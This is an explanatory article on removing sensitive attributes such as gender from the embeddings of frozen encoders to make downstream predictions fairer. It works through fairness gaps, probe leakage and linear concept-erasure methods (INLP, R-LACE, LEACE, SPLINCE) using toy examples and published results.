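# Removing sensitive information from a trained model's embeddings to make its uses fairer

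## What does it mean to debias the embeddings of a trained model?

Most machine-learning systems that handle text or images work in two stages. A large network, the encoder, turns each input into an embedding, which is a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers computed at one of the network's inner layers. A second and usually much smaller model, the head, turns that vector into a prediction. Embeddings often reveal a person's sex, race or age, even when the task has no use for it. Such a characteristic is called a sensitive attribute when predictions should not depend on it. Debiasing the embeddings means editing the vectors after the encoder has been trained, so that they carry less information about the sensitive attribute or so that this information has less influence on the head's predictions. Researchers call an edit concept erasure if it aims to make one chosen attribute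 unpredictable from the embedding while otherwise changing the embedding as little as possible.

### One encoder, several heads

A supplier might sell access to a résumé encoder that it trained on general text and then froze, so its weights no longer change. A hospital uses the encoder to score applicants for nursing posts, a bank to predict which recruits will stay longer than a year, and a recruitment agency to sort résumés by occupation. The encoder f turns a résumé x into the embedding z = f(x), and each customer fits its own head g, which outputs the prediction g(z). None of the customers needs the data or computers to train a large network, but they all receive the same z, so any information z contains about an applicant's sex reaches every head.

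A pretrained model's embeddings usually hold a good deal of sensitive information. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) tested nine pretrained text encoders on FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 synthetic applicant profiles with short biographies. The set has as many men as women, so guessing is right half the time. A small neural network given a biography's embedding and a few structured fields, such as education and experience, correctly predicted the applicant's gender in 97 to 99.5 percent of test profiles. Much of this is unsurprising, since the biographies contained names, pronouns and titles. Without them, accuracy fell to between 74.5 and 80 percent, still far above chance. The largest commercial model in the comparison, from OpenAI, leaked the most gender information.

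Ordinary wording carries the remaining signal about a person's sex. Men more often use words such as "executed" and "captured" in their résumés, according to *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021). In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call such indirect ways of predicting an attribute from other features "redundant encodings". Because of these encodings, leaving sex out of the input does not work. Training an encoder to represent text well preserves them, since the usual training objective does not penalise them.

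Face recognition networks show the same thing in a purer form, because they can be trained on identity alone. For *SensitiveNets* (2019), researchers took a network trained only to verify whether two photographs show the same person, froze it, and fitted a single classification layer on 9,000 images. That layer could classify gender and ethnicity accurately even from a tenth of the network's output features. In *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?* (2019), Dhar, Bansal and colleagues estimated how much information the vectors of two such networks contain about age, sex and the direction of the head. The final layer contained the most about age and the least about head direction. All three amounts shrank as training went on, so training for identity removes some of this information, but not all of it.

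A better encoder does not necessarily produce embeddings with less sensitive information. In networks that recognise people by their bodies, a plain logistic regression can predict gender from the embeddings, and *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) reports that the networks best at identification seem to retain more information unrelated to identity than the weaker ones.

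### How a head comes to rely on the attribute

An attribute in the embedding affects decisions only if a head uses it, and ordinary training is enough to make a head do so. Suppose the hospital's training labels are scores from past recruiters who marked women down. A linear head computes w·z + b, where z is the embedding, w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the average embeddings of men and of women, the head's average scores for the two groups differ by exactly w·(μ₁ − μ₀). Because the labels contain a gap between the groups, training can reduce the head's error by tilting w towards μ₁ − μ₀, even though the hospital never gave the head a column for sex.

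The effect is visible in FairCVdb because each profile has two scores, an unbiased one and one that the dataset's designers skewed by gender. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained heads on the skewed scores. They then counted how many of the qualified applicants, meaning the 100 best by the unbiased scores, appeared in each head's top 100. Across the nine encoders, the heads' top 100s included 90 to 98 percent of the qualified men and 35 to 47 percent of the qualified women, even though the researchers had chosen the heads' settings partly to keep the score distributions of men and women similar. With names and pronouns removed from the biographies, the figures were 78 to 86 percent for men and 61 to 71 percent for women. The profiles are synthetic and the designers added the bias deliberately, so this is good evidence for the mechanism but little evidence of its size in real hiring.

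Unfairness also has sources other than skewed labels. Chouldechova and Roth (2018) describe one in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*. When one rule cannot fit two groups, a model that minimises average error will fit the larger group better. Hiding group membership from the head does not obviously help in that case.

### Measuring unfair predictions

Two measures recur throughout this field, and we can compute both from a small table of invented counts. Suppose the hospital's head screens 100 men and 100 women and recommends some of them for interview.

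| | Qualified, recommended | Qualified, rejected | Unqualified, recommended | Unqualified, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 48 | 12 | 12 | 28 |
| Women | 24 | 16 | 9 | 51 |

The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions, regardless of who was qualified. The head recommends 60 of 100 men and 33 of 100 women, so the gap is 0.60 − 0.33 = 0.27.

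The equalized odds gap compares the groups' recommendation rates separately for qualified and unqualified applicants. Among qualified applicants, the head recommends 48 of 60 men and 24 of 40 women, so the true positive rates are 0.80 and 0.60, a difference of 0.20. Among unqualified applicants, it recommends 12 of 40 men and 9 of 60 women, so the false positive rates are 0.30 and 0.15, a difference of 0.15.

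Papers combine these two differences into one number in different ways. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) adds the absolute differences, which gives 0.35 here. Another common choice is the larger of the two, 0.20. *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* (Savani, White and Govindarajulu, 2020) averages the signed differences, which gives 0.175. Published gaps are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same formula.

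One gap can also be zero when the other is not. In the table, 60 men and 40 women are qualified, so a flawless head that recommends exactly those people has an equalized odds gap of zero and a demographic parity gap of 0.20. Hardt and colleagues, who proposed equalized odds, objected that demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor whenever the groups' true rates differ. They also objected that a careless decision-maker can satisfy it. Suppose the hospital recommends 50 of its qualified men and 50 women drawn by lot, of whom on average 20 are qualified. The demographic parity gap is now zero, but the true positive rates are 0.83 for men and 0.50 for women, and the false positive rates are 0 and 0.50. Adding the absolute differences gives 0.83, which correctly shows a large disparity. Averaging the signed differences gives only about −0.08, because they have opposite signs and nearly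 cancel.

Equalized odds has its own weakness in the résumé example because it needs a trustworthy record of who was qualified. If the hospital has only the old recruiters' verdicts, a head that reproduces them perfectly will have a gap of zero, even if the verdicts were biased.

### Leakage, and two senses of fairness

Both gaps describe predictions. To examine the embedding itself, researchers train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the sensitive attribute from the embeddings. Leakage is how well the probe predicts that attribute for people it has not seen. The neural network that guessed applicants' gender from FairCVdb biographies served as a probe, though it also used the structured fields.

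A leakage figure is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate a constant guess would be. Madras and colleagues worked with patient records in which always guessing the larger age group is right about 74 percent of the time. Their probes reached 79 percent on ordinary embeddings and 76 percent on embeddings trained to hide age. That drop of three points is small, but it is more than half of the probes' advantage over the constant guess. Leakage also depends on the kind of probe. Even if no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, a property known as linear guardedness, a non-linear one still may. Chouldechova and Roth warn that customers may recover an attribute if their models are more powerful than the ones used to hide it.

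By a fair embedding, people can mean one that leaks little information about the sensitive attribute (representational fairness) or one that leads to small gaps between groups in the predictions of a model built on it (downstream fairness). *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* (2021) reports both leakage, at the last hidden layer and at the model's output, and the gap in true positive rates.

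Even if the hospital adjusted its own head until both gaps vanished, the bank would still receive embeddings that reveal everyone's sex. *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) argues that the embedding matters because the sensitive information left in it can be misused and can make the next task unfair. Conversely, if z is statistically independent of the attribute, every head that uses only z has a demographic parity gap of zero. Practical edits do not reach full independence, however. In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) examined whether low leakage yields fair predictions in practice and noted that nobody had studied this systematically.

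### Where one can intervene

The literature usually sorts remedies by whether they act before, during or after training. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, collected 341 publications, nearly all of them from before August 2022, and found 123 that change the training data, 212 that change the training and 56 that act on a trained model. Seventy publications combined more than one type. The survey covers tabular data, where training a fresh model is cheap. For a pretrained encoder, a finer division is more useful:

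1. The training data. The supplier can relabel, reweight or rewrite examples before training. For an encoder that already exists, this means training it again.
2. The training objective. The supplier can add a penalty for unfair predictions, or for embeddings that reveal the attribute. This too requires a new training run.
3. The trained weights. Someone with access to the finished network can adjust its parameters.
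4. The embeddings. The encoder stays as it is, and a function e goes between it and the head, so that the prediction becomes g(e(z)).
5. The final predictions. A customer can correct its head's decisions, for instance with a different threshold for each group, as Hardt and colleagues propose.

Methods that debias embeddings overlap with methods that change how a model is trained. Wan, Zha and colleagues (2021) classify the adjustment of pretrained representations as a training-time method in *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness*. FairNVT freezes the encoder's own weights but attaches small modules to its layers and trains them together with the head, so it belongs partly with methods that change the training objective and partly with methods that change the embeddings.

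Editing the embeddings is attractive in the résumé example because the supplier computes e once, nobody retrains the encoder, and the hospital, the bank and the agency all receive e(z) instead of z. Correcting one customer's final predictions does nothing for the other customers' heads. Hardt and colleagues' version of that correction also requires each applicant's group when the decision is made. Many edits need the attribute only in the fitting data, the labelled examples used to compute the edit. Tang and colleagues, for example, use attribute labels only in training.

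Editing embeddings requires access to them, which a firm that buys only finished scores does not have. It usually also requires labels for the sensitive attribute, which a company may not hold. Some recent work tries to avoid the need for these labels. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) presents an edit for frozen models that does not require the bias to be specified.

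Sometimes it is easier to remove sensitive information from the text before it reaches the model. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys found that removing gendered terms from biographies made heads fairer than leaving the biographies unchanged and training the layers above the encoder to suppress gender. A firm that can clean its text should probably start there, but photographs of faces have no comparable list of words to delete.

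### From fair training to editing finished models

The idea of a fair embedding that many parties can share is older than today's pretrained encoders. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) imagined an impartial party that turns people's records into sanitised representations, and vendors who may build classifiers only on those. Their method describes each person by probabilities of belonging to a set of learned prototypes. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses: the difference between the groups' average probabilities, the error in reconstructing the record, and the error in predicting the outcome. In a small test of transfer, or whether the benefit carries over to another task, they trained representations for predicting income, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and reused them to predict age. Accuracy fell by less than 7 percent and the demographic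 parity gap by more than 97 percent. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) argues that empirical results of this kind show only that one particular learner did not produce unfair predictions. Madras and colleagues trained the encoder against an adversary that tries to recover the attribute, and proved that the best possible adversary's score limits the demographic parity gap of every head. They also made transfer the main aim. On insurance records of some 60,000 patients, with age as the sensitive attribute, they froze the encoder and trained ten new heads, without any fairness constraint, to predict claims for ten medical conditions. Their approach was the fairest of five on seven of the ten conditions. Heads trained on a network regularised for fair predictions on the original task were, on average, about as unfair as heads trained on a network with no constraint.

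These methods all require control over the encoder's training, but by the late 2010s a typical user was downloading a finished model. Researchers had begun to edit finished word vectors by 2016. In 2020, Savani and colleagues named the wider problem "intra-processing". An intra-processing algorithm takes a trained model and a dataset, typically not the one used for the original training, and returns a model with fairer predictions on the task at hand. Their simplest version multiplies every weight by random noise and keeps the best result; others optimise one layer at a time, or fine-tune the network against a critic that estimates its bias. All of them change weights, so each run yields one model for one task. Savani and colleagues also trained the same network from ten random starting points and found that its bias varied about ten times as much as its accuracy, so two equally accurate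 models can need very different amounts of correction. Dhar, Gleason and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Gender-Neutral Face Descriptors for Mitigating Bias in Face Recognition*, changed the embeddings instead of the weights. They took face embeddings from recognition networks that were already available and trained a further model to remove gender from them. This reduced both gender leakage and the difference in verification accuracy between men and women, but also somewhat reduced recognition performance.

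## How does a linear projection remove a sensitive attribute?

A linear projection deletes one or more directions from an embedding. For a vector u of length one, the dot product z·u measures how far the embedding z extends along u. Replacing z with z − (z·u)u reduces that extent to zero and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. If u were the only direction in which men's and women's résumés differed, this subtraction would hide an applicant's sex from every user of the embedding. Choosing the direction is difficult, and researchers took from 2016 to 2023 to find the choice that is provably best against linear probes.

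### A gender direction chosen by hand

In *Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues worked on word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. In those embeddings, "she" was closer to "nurse" than "he" was to "doctor", according to Shi, Ding and colleagues in *Debiasing with Sufficient Projection* (2024). To find a direction for gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the vectors of paired words, such as "he" and "she", "son" and "daughter" or "John" and "Mary", and computed the main directions of these differences. They then set the components of gender-neutral words along those directions to zero and shifted the neutral words until each was equally far from the male and the female words.

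The edit removed less gender information than it seemed to. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found in *Lipstick on a Pig* that words with a male slant before the edit still clustered together after it, as did words with a female slant. Gender must therefore also have been encoded in directions that nobody had identified.

### Letting a classifier find the directions

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, replaced the hand-picked word pairs with a procedure that learns directions from labelled data. They named it iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. For an attribute with two values it runs as follows:

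1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the embeddings in the fitting data. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Delete the direction w from every embedding. The classifier now gives everyone the same score. (The vectors with w·z = 0 make up the classifier's nullspace, hence the name.)
3. Train a new classifier on the edited embeddings and delete its direction too.
4. Stop when a new classifier can do no better than guess the commoner group.

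All the deletions combine into a single matrix P, which the supplier can apply to anyone's embedding without knowing their group. Each round removes one dimension from the embedding.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe word vectors, which do not vary with context. They used the he–she direction only to label words, taking the 7,500 most male-leaning and the 7,500 most female-leaning of the 150,000 most common. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100 percent to 49.3 percent after 35 rounds. To check that INLP's advantage did not come only from removing more directions, they also compared ten learned directions with ten derived from Bolukbasi and colleagues' word pairs. A linear classifier still reached 80.7 percent accuracy after removal of the word-pair directions, but only 54.4 percent after removal of the learned ones. The edit did not obviously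 harm the meanings of words, since the vectors' agreement with human judgements of similarity rose from 0.373 to 0.489 on one standard test. However, many words stayed among their old neighbours. The correlation between how far an occupation had originally leaned male or female and the share of gender-slanted words among its hundred nearest neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

These numbers are dated, because encoders that represent words in context have replaced GloVe for most purposes. They are still sufficient evidence against using hand-picked directions.

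A toy example explains why INLP needs so many rounds. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, z₁ and z₂. There are as many men as women, and the average embedding is (1, 0) for men and (−1, 0) for women. Across everyone, each number has variance 2 and their covariance is 1. A least-squares probe for sex then has weights proportional to (2, −1). The probe gives weight to z₂, even though its average is the same in both groups, because z₂ is correlated with z₁ within each group and so helps cancel the variation in z₁ that is unrelated to sex.

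Deleting the direction (2, −1) moves the two groups' averages to (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4), which still differ. If both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, the best linear probe's accuracy falls from 92 percent to 61 percent, when it should fall to 50 percent. A second round removes the remaining difference by deleting the only dimension left, which turns every embedding into (0, 0).

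Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar loss in their 2020 experiments on tweets. They trained a network to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad, using 100,000 tweets, half by speakers of African American English and half by speakers of Standard American English. They varied how strongly dialect and mood were correlated. When both dialects were equally common among the happy tweets, INLP reduced the difference in true positive rates between the dialects from 0.19 to 0.16 and lowered accuracy by one point. When 80 percent of the happy tweets were in African American English, the difference fell from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84 to 67 percent. Some of that loss was to be expected, because the unedited network could use dialect as a clue to mood. But 67 percent is also well below the 76 percent that the network reached when dialect gave no clue, which suggests that the projection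 also deleted information about mood.

### A game between a probe and a projection

INLP always deletes the direction that best predicts the attribute at that moment. That need not be the direction whose deletion would hurt prediction most, as the toy example shows. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, went after the second kind of direction. They set up a game between a linear predictor with weights θ and a projection P that deletes k dimensions. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) writes the game as

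min over θ, max over P, of Σₙ ℓ(aₙ, θ·Pzₙ),

where aₙ is the attribute of person n and ℓ is the predictor's loss. The predictor never sees the original embedding, only the projected one.

The set of projections that delete exactly k dimensions is awkward to search because the average of two such projections is usually not a projection. The method therefore searches a larger set that also includes all the averages. This is the "relaxed" part of its name, relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (R-LACE). It alternates between changing θ to lower the loss and changing P to raise it, then converts P back into a true projection at the end.

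In the toy example, a game over one dimension should lead to deleting (1, 0), the direction in which the two averages differ. One deletion is then enough, where INLP needed two, but someone has to tune the training loop.

### Why equal averages are enough

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) divides the methods into two groups. The earlier ones, INLP and R-LACE, test whether a probe can still predict the attribute and stop when it cannot. The newer ones, LEACE and SPLINCE, use averages and covariances, which can be computed directly. A theorem about linear guardedness connects the two groups.

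Ravfogel and colleagues called an attribute linearly guarded if no linear classifier could predict it more accurately than always guessing the most common group. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) used loss instead of accuracy. Under their definition, an embedding linearly guards an attribute if no predictor of the form w·z + b achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any loss that is convex in the prediction. This covers ordinary linear and logistic regression, because squared error and logistic loss are both convex. Belrose and colleagues also proved that an embedding linearly guards an attribute exactly when every group has the same average embedding.

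One half of the proof assumes that all groups have the same average embedding μ. A linear predictor's average prediction is then w·μ + b in every group. By Jensen's inequality, if the loss is convex, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average prediction. Predicting w·μ + b for everyone therefore does at least as well as the linear predictor, so no linear predictor can beat the best constant prediction.

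The other half assumes that no linear predictor beats the best constant under the logistic loss. Let a be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let p be the share of women. The best constant predictor assigns everyone probability p of being a woman. Since no change in the weights w can improve on it, the slope of the expected loss with respect to w must be zero at w = 0. That slope is the average of (p − a)z. So p times the overall average embedding equals the average of a·z, which is p times the women's average. Dividing by p, the women's average equals the overall average, so the men's average must equal it too.

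Equal averages are equivalent to zero covariance between the attribute and each coordinate of the embedding. They also remove the difference between groups that let the hospital's head learn the recruiters' bias. The difference in average scores is w·(μ₁ − μ₀), so when μ₁ = μ₀ it is zero whatever weights w a customer's head has.

The guarantee is about average scores, but decisions usually depend on a threshold. Suppose an embedding is a single number, which is −1 for 90 percent of men and 9 for the rest, and 1 for 90 percent of women and −9 for the rest. Both averages are zero, so the number linearly guards sex. But a rule that labels everyone above zero a woman is right 90 percent of the time, and a head that recommends everyone above zero has a demographic parity gap of 0.80. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because the few people with extreme values would make its loss too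 large, but the hospital might arrive at it while training for something else.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, make a related point about measures that rank people. They also note that a supplier estimates the group averages from fitting data, so the averages are exactly equal only in that data. A linear probe trained on the same data is bound to find nothing. Leakage figures are therefore informative only when measured on people whose data was not used to fit the edit.

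### The smallest change that works

Many edits make the averages equal. Replacing every embedding with zeros is one of them. Belrose and colleagues looked for the edit that does so with the smallest expected squared change to the embedding, among all edits that multiply by a matrix and add a constant. They found a formula for it and named the method LEACE, for least-squares concept erasure:

e(z) = z − W⁺QW(z − μ).

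- μ is the average of all embeddings in the fitting data, so z − μ is a person's deviation from the average.
- W is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the embeddings' covariance matrix Σ. After multiplication by W, every direction has variance one and no two coordinates correlate.
- Q is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened embedding covaries with the attribute. For two groups there is just one such direction, W(μ₁ − μ₀). Q keeps the part of the vector that lies along it and discards the rest.
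- W⁺ undoes the whitening. (It is the pseudoinverse of W, which equals the ordinary inverse when W has one.)

LEACE centres and whitens the embedding, isolates the part that is linearly related to the attribute, converts that part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it from the embedding. Whitening makes that part uncorrelated with the rest, so LEACE can remove it without losing information that the rest could provide.

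For two groups the formula becomes simpler. Write d for μ₁ − μ₀. Then

e(z) = z − m(z)·d,

where m(z) is the score of a least-squares probe for the attribute, shifted so that its overall average is zero and scaled so that its average is exactly one unit higher in group 1 than in group 0. Subtracting m(z) times d therefore moves the two averages together. INLP with a least-squares classifier uses the same probe, but it subtracts along the probe's weights instead of along d, and that is why it misses.

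In the toy example d is (2, 0) and the probe's weights are proportional to (2, −1). The score with the right scale is (2z₁ − z₂)/4, and subtracting it times (2, 0) gives

e(z₁, z₂) = (z₂/2, z₂).

Both group averages become (0, 0). Since z₂ has variance 2 and covariance 1 with z₁, the best linear guess at z₁ from z₂ is z₂/2. LEACE replaces z₁ with this guess, which has the same average in both groups because z₂ does. The expected squared change is the average of (z₁ − z₂/2)², or 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Deleting z₁ would instead give an expected squared change of 2, the full variance of z₁.

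| Edit | (z₁, z₂) becomes | Group averages afterwards | Expected squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | ((z₁ + 2z₂)/5, (2z₁ + 4z₂)/5) | (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4) | 1.2 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | both (0, 0) | 4 |
| Deleting z₁ | (0, z₂) | both (0, 0) | 2 |
| LEACE | (z₂/2, z₂) | both (0, 0) | 1.5 |
| Subtracting each person's group average | (z₁ − 1, z₂) for men, (z₁ + 1, z₂) for women | both (0, 0) | 1 |

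The last row is a variant that Belrose and colleagues derive for suppliers who know each person's group when the system is used. It changes the embedding least, but few employers would want a system that needs an applicant's sex in order to remove it from the embedding. The LEACE formula also works for a numerical attribute, such as age in years, but its guarantee then covers only predictors that minimise squared error.

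### Methods that had reached the goal without proving it

The theorem shows that some earlier methods already achieved linear guardedness. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed Mean Projection, which deletes the single direction d (z₁ in the toy example). On GloVe, they found that one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. INLP did better on a test of association between names and stereotypes, and they could not fully explain why. They also observed that most of INLP's effects on the vectors came after the attribute was linearly guarded. That makes it doubtful that the extra rounds removed subtler forms of bias.

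Spectral attribute removal (SAL), from Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2023), extends this to attributes with several values. It computes the covariance between every coordinate of the embedding and every value of the attribute, finds the directions in which that covariance is largest, and removes them. With two groups, it is identical to Mean Projection. Fair PCA, from Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), also compresses the embedding. Like ordinary principal component analysis, it produces a shorter vector that retains as much variance as possible, but it also requires that vector to have no covariance with the attribute. Belrose and colleagues showed that SAL and fair PCA both guarantee linear guardedness with suitable settings, but change the embedding more than necessary.

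SAL can damage a model much more than LEACE does. In a test on language models, unrelated to fairness, Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech, such as noun or verb, at every layer. Meta's 2023 model LLaMA 7B needed 0.69 bits to predict each byte of text before the edit, 1.73 after LEACE and 3.24 after SAL. Deleting the same number of random directions made no difference. Both methods remove all the linear information about parts of speech, so the gap between 1.73 and 3.24 is damage to other things. However, LEACE can make vectors longer, which an orthogonal projection such as SAL never does. In some models the lengths grew from layer to layer until the computation failed, and Belrose and colleagues had to blend LEACE with SAL to prevent this.

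Shi and colleagues choose the directions differently. They assume that the attribute depends on the embedding through a few directions, but that the dependence can be linear or nonlinear. They train a classifier for the attribute, sort the embeddings into 100 slices by its output, and use the slices to estimate which directions to delete. They then remove those directions with an ordinary projection.

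### Results on occupation prediction

The field's standard test is Bias in Bios, a dataset of nearly 400,000 short biographies from the web, which De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues published in 2019. Each biography is labelled with a gender and one of 28 professions. A linear head predicts the profession from the biography's embedding. Researchers compute the difference between men's and women's true positive rates for each profession, then take the root mean square of the 28 differences. In unedited models, the difference for a profession correlates strongly with the share of women in it. For example, the head correctly classifies a larger share of female nurses than of male nurses.

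All the numbers below predate 2025 and are history. The strongest encoder among them is BERT, which Google released in 2018.

| Edit and embedding | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| INLP, averaged word vectors | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| INLP, BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| LEACE, BERT | 79.3% | 77.3% | 0.198 | 0.084 |
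| LEACE, BERT, head refitted | 79.3% | 78.1% | 0.198 | 0.158 |

For BERT, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers, so INLP deleted up to 300 dimensions, while LEACE deleted one. Belrose and colleagues also compared how well a logistic regression could recover gender from the edited BERT embeddings. Only LEACE reduced its accuracy to chance with a small change to the embeddings. R-LACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE also ran about a hundred times faster.

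As the last two rows show, LEACE cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose back to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the head on the edited embeddings. In the résumé example, every customer fits its own head to the edited embeddings, so 0.158 is the relevant figure. INLP's heads were also fitted after the edit, and its gap on BERT was 0.095. In these two experiments, INLP, the cruder method, led to fairer predictions than LEACE but reduced accuracy much more.

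A refinement in INLP's set-up probably explains part of this. True positive rates compare men and women within a profession, and gender can be undetectable in embeddings across the whole population but detectable among nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained each of their classifiers on the biographies of one randomly chosen profession. LEACE equalises the average embeddings of men and women only across the whole population, though a later version by He and colleagues equalises them within each value of the task label. The two biography experiments also differ in other ways, so it is unclear from them how much the refinement contributed.

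### Keeping what the task needs

LEACE can be applied without knowing what the embeddings will be used for. This suits a supplier with many customers, but it also means that LEACE doesn't distinguish between changes to useful and useless directions. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add the task label y to the problem. Their method, SPLINCE, makes the smallest expected squared change to the embeddings that reduces their covariance with the attribute to zero and leaves their covariance with y unchanged.

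With two groups, SPLINCE and LEACE both replace an embedding z with z − m(z)·d, but they use different scores m. LEACE uses the linear score with the smallest variance among those whose group averages differ by one unit. SPLINCE uses the one with the smallest variance among those that are also uncorrelated with y, so subtracting m(z)·d does not change the embedding's covariance with y.

Suppose that in the toy example z₁ and z₂ each have covariance 1 with the label. LEACE reduces the first covariance to 0.5 and leaves the second at 1. SPLINCE maps (z₁, z₂) to (z₂, z₂), which keeps both covariances at 1 and makes both group averages (0, 0). Its expected squared change is 2, compared with 1.5 for LEACE. The goals of equalizing the group averages and preserving the label covariances conflict only if the vector of label covariances points in the same direction as d, because no linear edit can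 both delete a direction and preserve it.

For one common kind of head, keeping the embeddings' relation to the label does not improve predictions. Holstege and colleagues prove that if the customer trains a linear head from scratch on the edited embeddings, with no penalty on large weights, its predictions are the same after SPLINCE, which keeps that relation, as after LEACE.

In the toy example, LEACE outputs (z₂/2, z₂) and SPLINCE outputs (z₂, z₂). From either output, a linear head can compute only a multiple of z₂ plus a constant. Training therefore picks the best score from the same set in both cases and arrives at the same predictions. The same holds in general. For an attribute with two groups, let P and R be projections that delete the same direction d but may otherwise differ. An embedding z and its projection Rz differ only by a multiple of d, which P sends to zero, so Pz = P(Rz).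 Any linear score of Pz is therefore also a linear score of Rz, and the reverse is true too. The argument also applies to Mean Projection, so making the edit smaller has no benefit for such a head.

The methods differ when the head can't adapt fully. Most practitioners penalize large weights, which limits how far the head can adapt. To produce the score z₂, a head needs squared weights that sum to at least 0.8 after LEACE, 0.5 after SPLINCE and 1 after the plain deletion of z₁, so the penalty distorts the head least after SPLINCE. A frozen head can't adapt at all. If it was trained on the original embeddings to compute z₁ + z₂, it would output 1.5z₂ after LEACE and 2z₂ after SPLINCE. The methods also differ when the edit is made in the middle of a large network and nobody retrains the later layers. On Bias in Bios and on WinoBias, a test of whether models resolve pronouns by stereotype, Holstege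 and colleagues report that SPLINCE removes the protected attribute with less damage to the main task than earlier methods.

### The objection to removal by probe

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, challenge the assumption behind INLP and similar methods that the direction a probe uses is the one that encodes the attribute. A probe is trained only to predict the attribute accurately, so it will also use task features if they help. Removing the probe's direction can then destroy information the task needs or leave the attribute in place.

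In the toy example, INLP's probe gave weight to z₂, which contained no difference between the groups, so the first round damaged z₂ and still left the averages apart. The second round erased the rest. If z₂ had measured nursing experience, the hospital would have lost that information unnecessarily. *Shielded Representations* (2023) explains that, in general, every projection shortens the vectors, and enough rounds shrink them to zero. When Belrose and colleagues used 20 rounds of INLP to remove part-of-speech information from BERT, the embedding lost 360 dimensions, and a probe could still predict part of speech better than always guessing the most common one. LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions.

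Shauli Ravfogel, INLP's first author, agreed in an online discussion that cases like those of Kumar and colleagues exist, but argued that the methods work in practice and that one can test how robust the deleted directions are. He also pointed out that INLP must delete many dimensions even to hide an attribute in its own training data, so overfitting is not the cause. The toy example supports this, since INLP fails there even though the averages and covariances are exact. Later researchers have mostly agreed with the critics. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, recommend those two methods over INLP because, they argue, INLP also makes random changes to the embedding.

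The closed-form methods resolve much of the objection. They are proven to leave no linear trace of the attribute in the data used to fit them, so the claim doesn't rest on the failure of one particular probe. In the toy example, LEACE also keeps z₂ intact. The methods' guarantee does not extend to non-linear probes. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) both describe this as the main weakness of every linear method.

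They also cannot separate an attribute from a task feature if the two are correlated in the fitting data. Suppose that women in that data have more nursing experience on average than men. Then experience is part of d, and any deletion of d affects it. After any edit that achieves linear guardedness, every score a linear head can compute has the same average for men and women. Average experience differs between the two groups, so no linear head can recover experience exactly. SPLINCE can preserve the embedding's covariance with experience, but this limit still applies because it follows from linear guardedness itself.

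## How do gradient-guided and adversarial edits of the latent code work?

Several methods use trained classifiers to decide how far to move each person's embedding, and train the head on the moved embeddings. This lets them keep information that a particular task needs, but it also makes the result specific to that task. Linear projections instead apply one fixed rule to every embedding, and most ignore the task the embeddings will be used for.

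These edits mainly use the gradient of a classifier's loss with respect to its input embedding z, which is a vector with one entry for each coordinate of z. An entry is large if a small change in that coordinate would change the loss a lot, so the gradient shows which coordinates matter most to the prediction for the person z represents. Moving z a small step along the gradient makes the prediction worse, and moving it the opposite way improves it.

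### Moving the code with two gradients

*Model Debiasing via Gradient-based Explanation on Representation* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents DVGE, a method that combines a gradient from a classifier of the sensitive attribute with a gradient from the task's own head. DVGE starts from a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder network compresses an input into a short vector and a decoder network reconstructs the input from it. This vector is an embedding, usually called a latent code.

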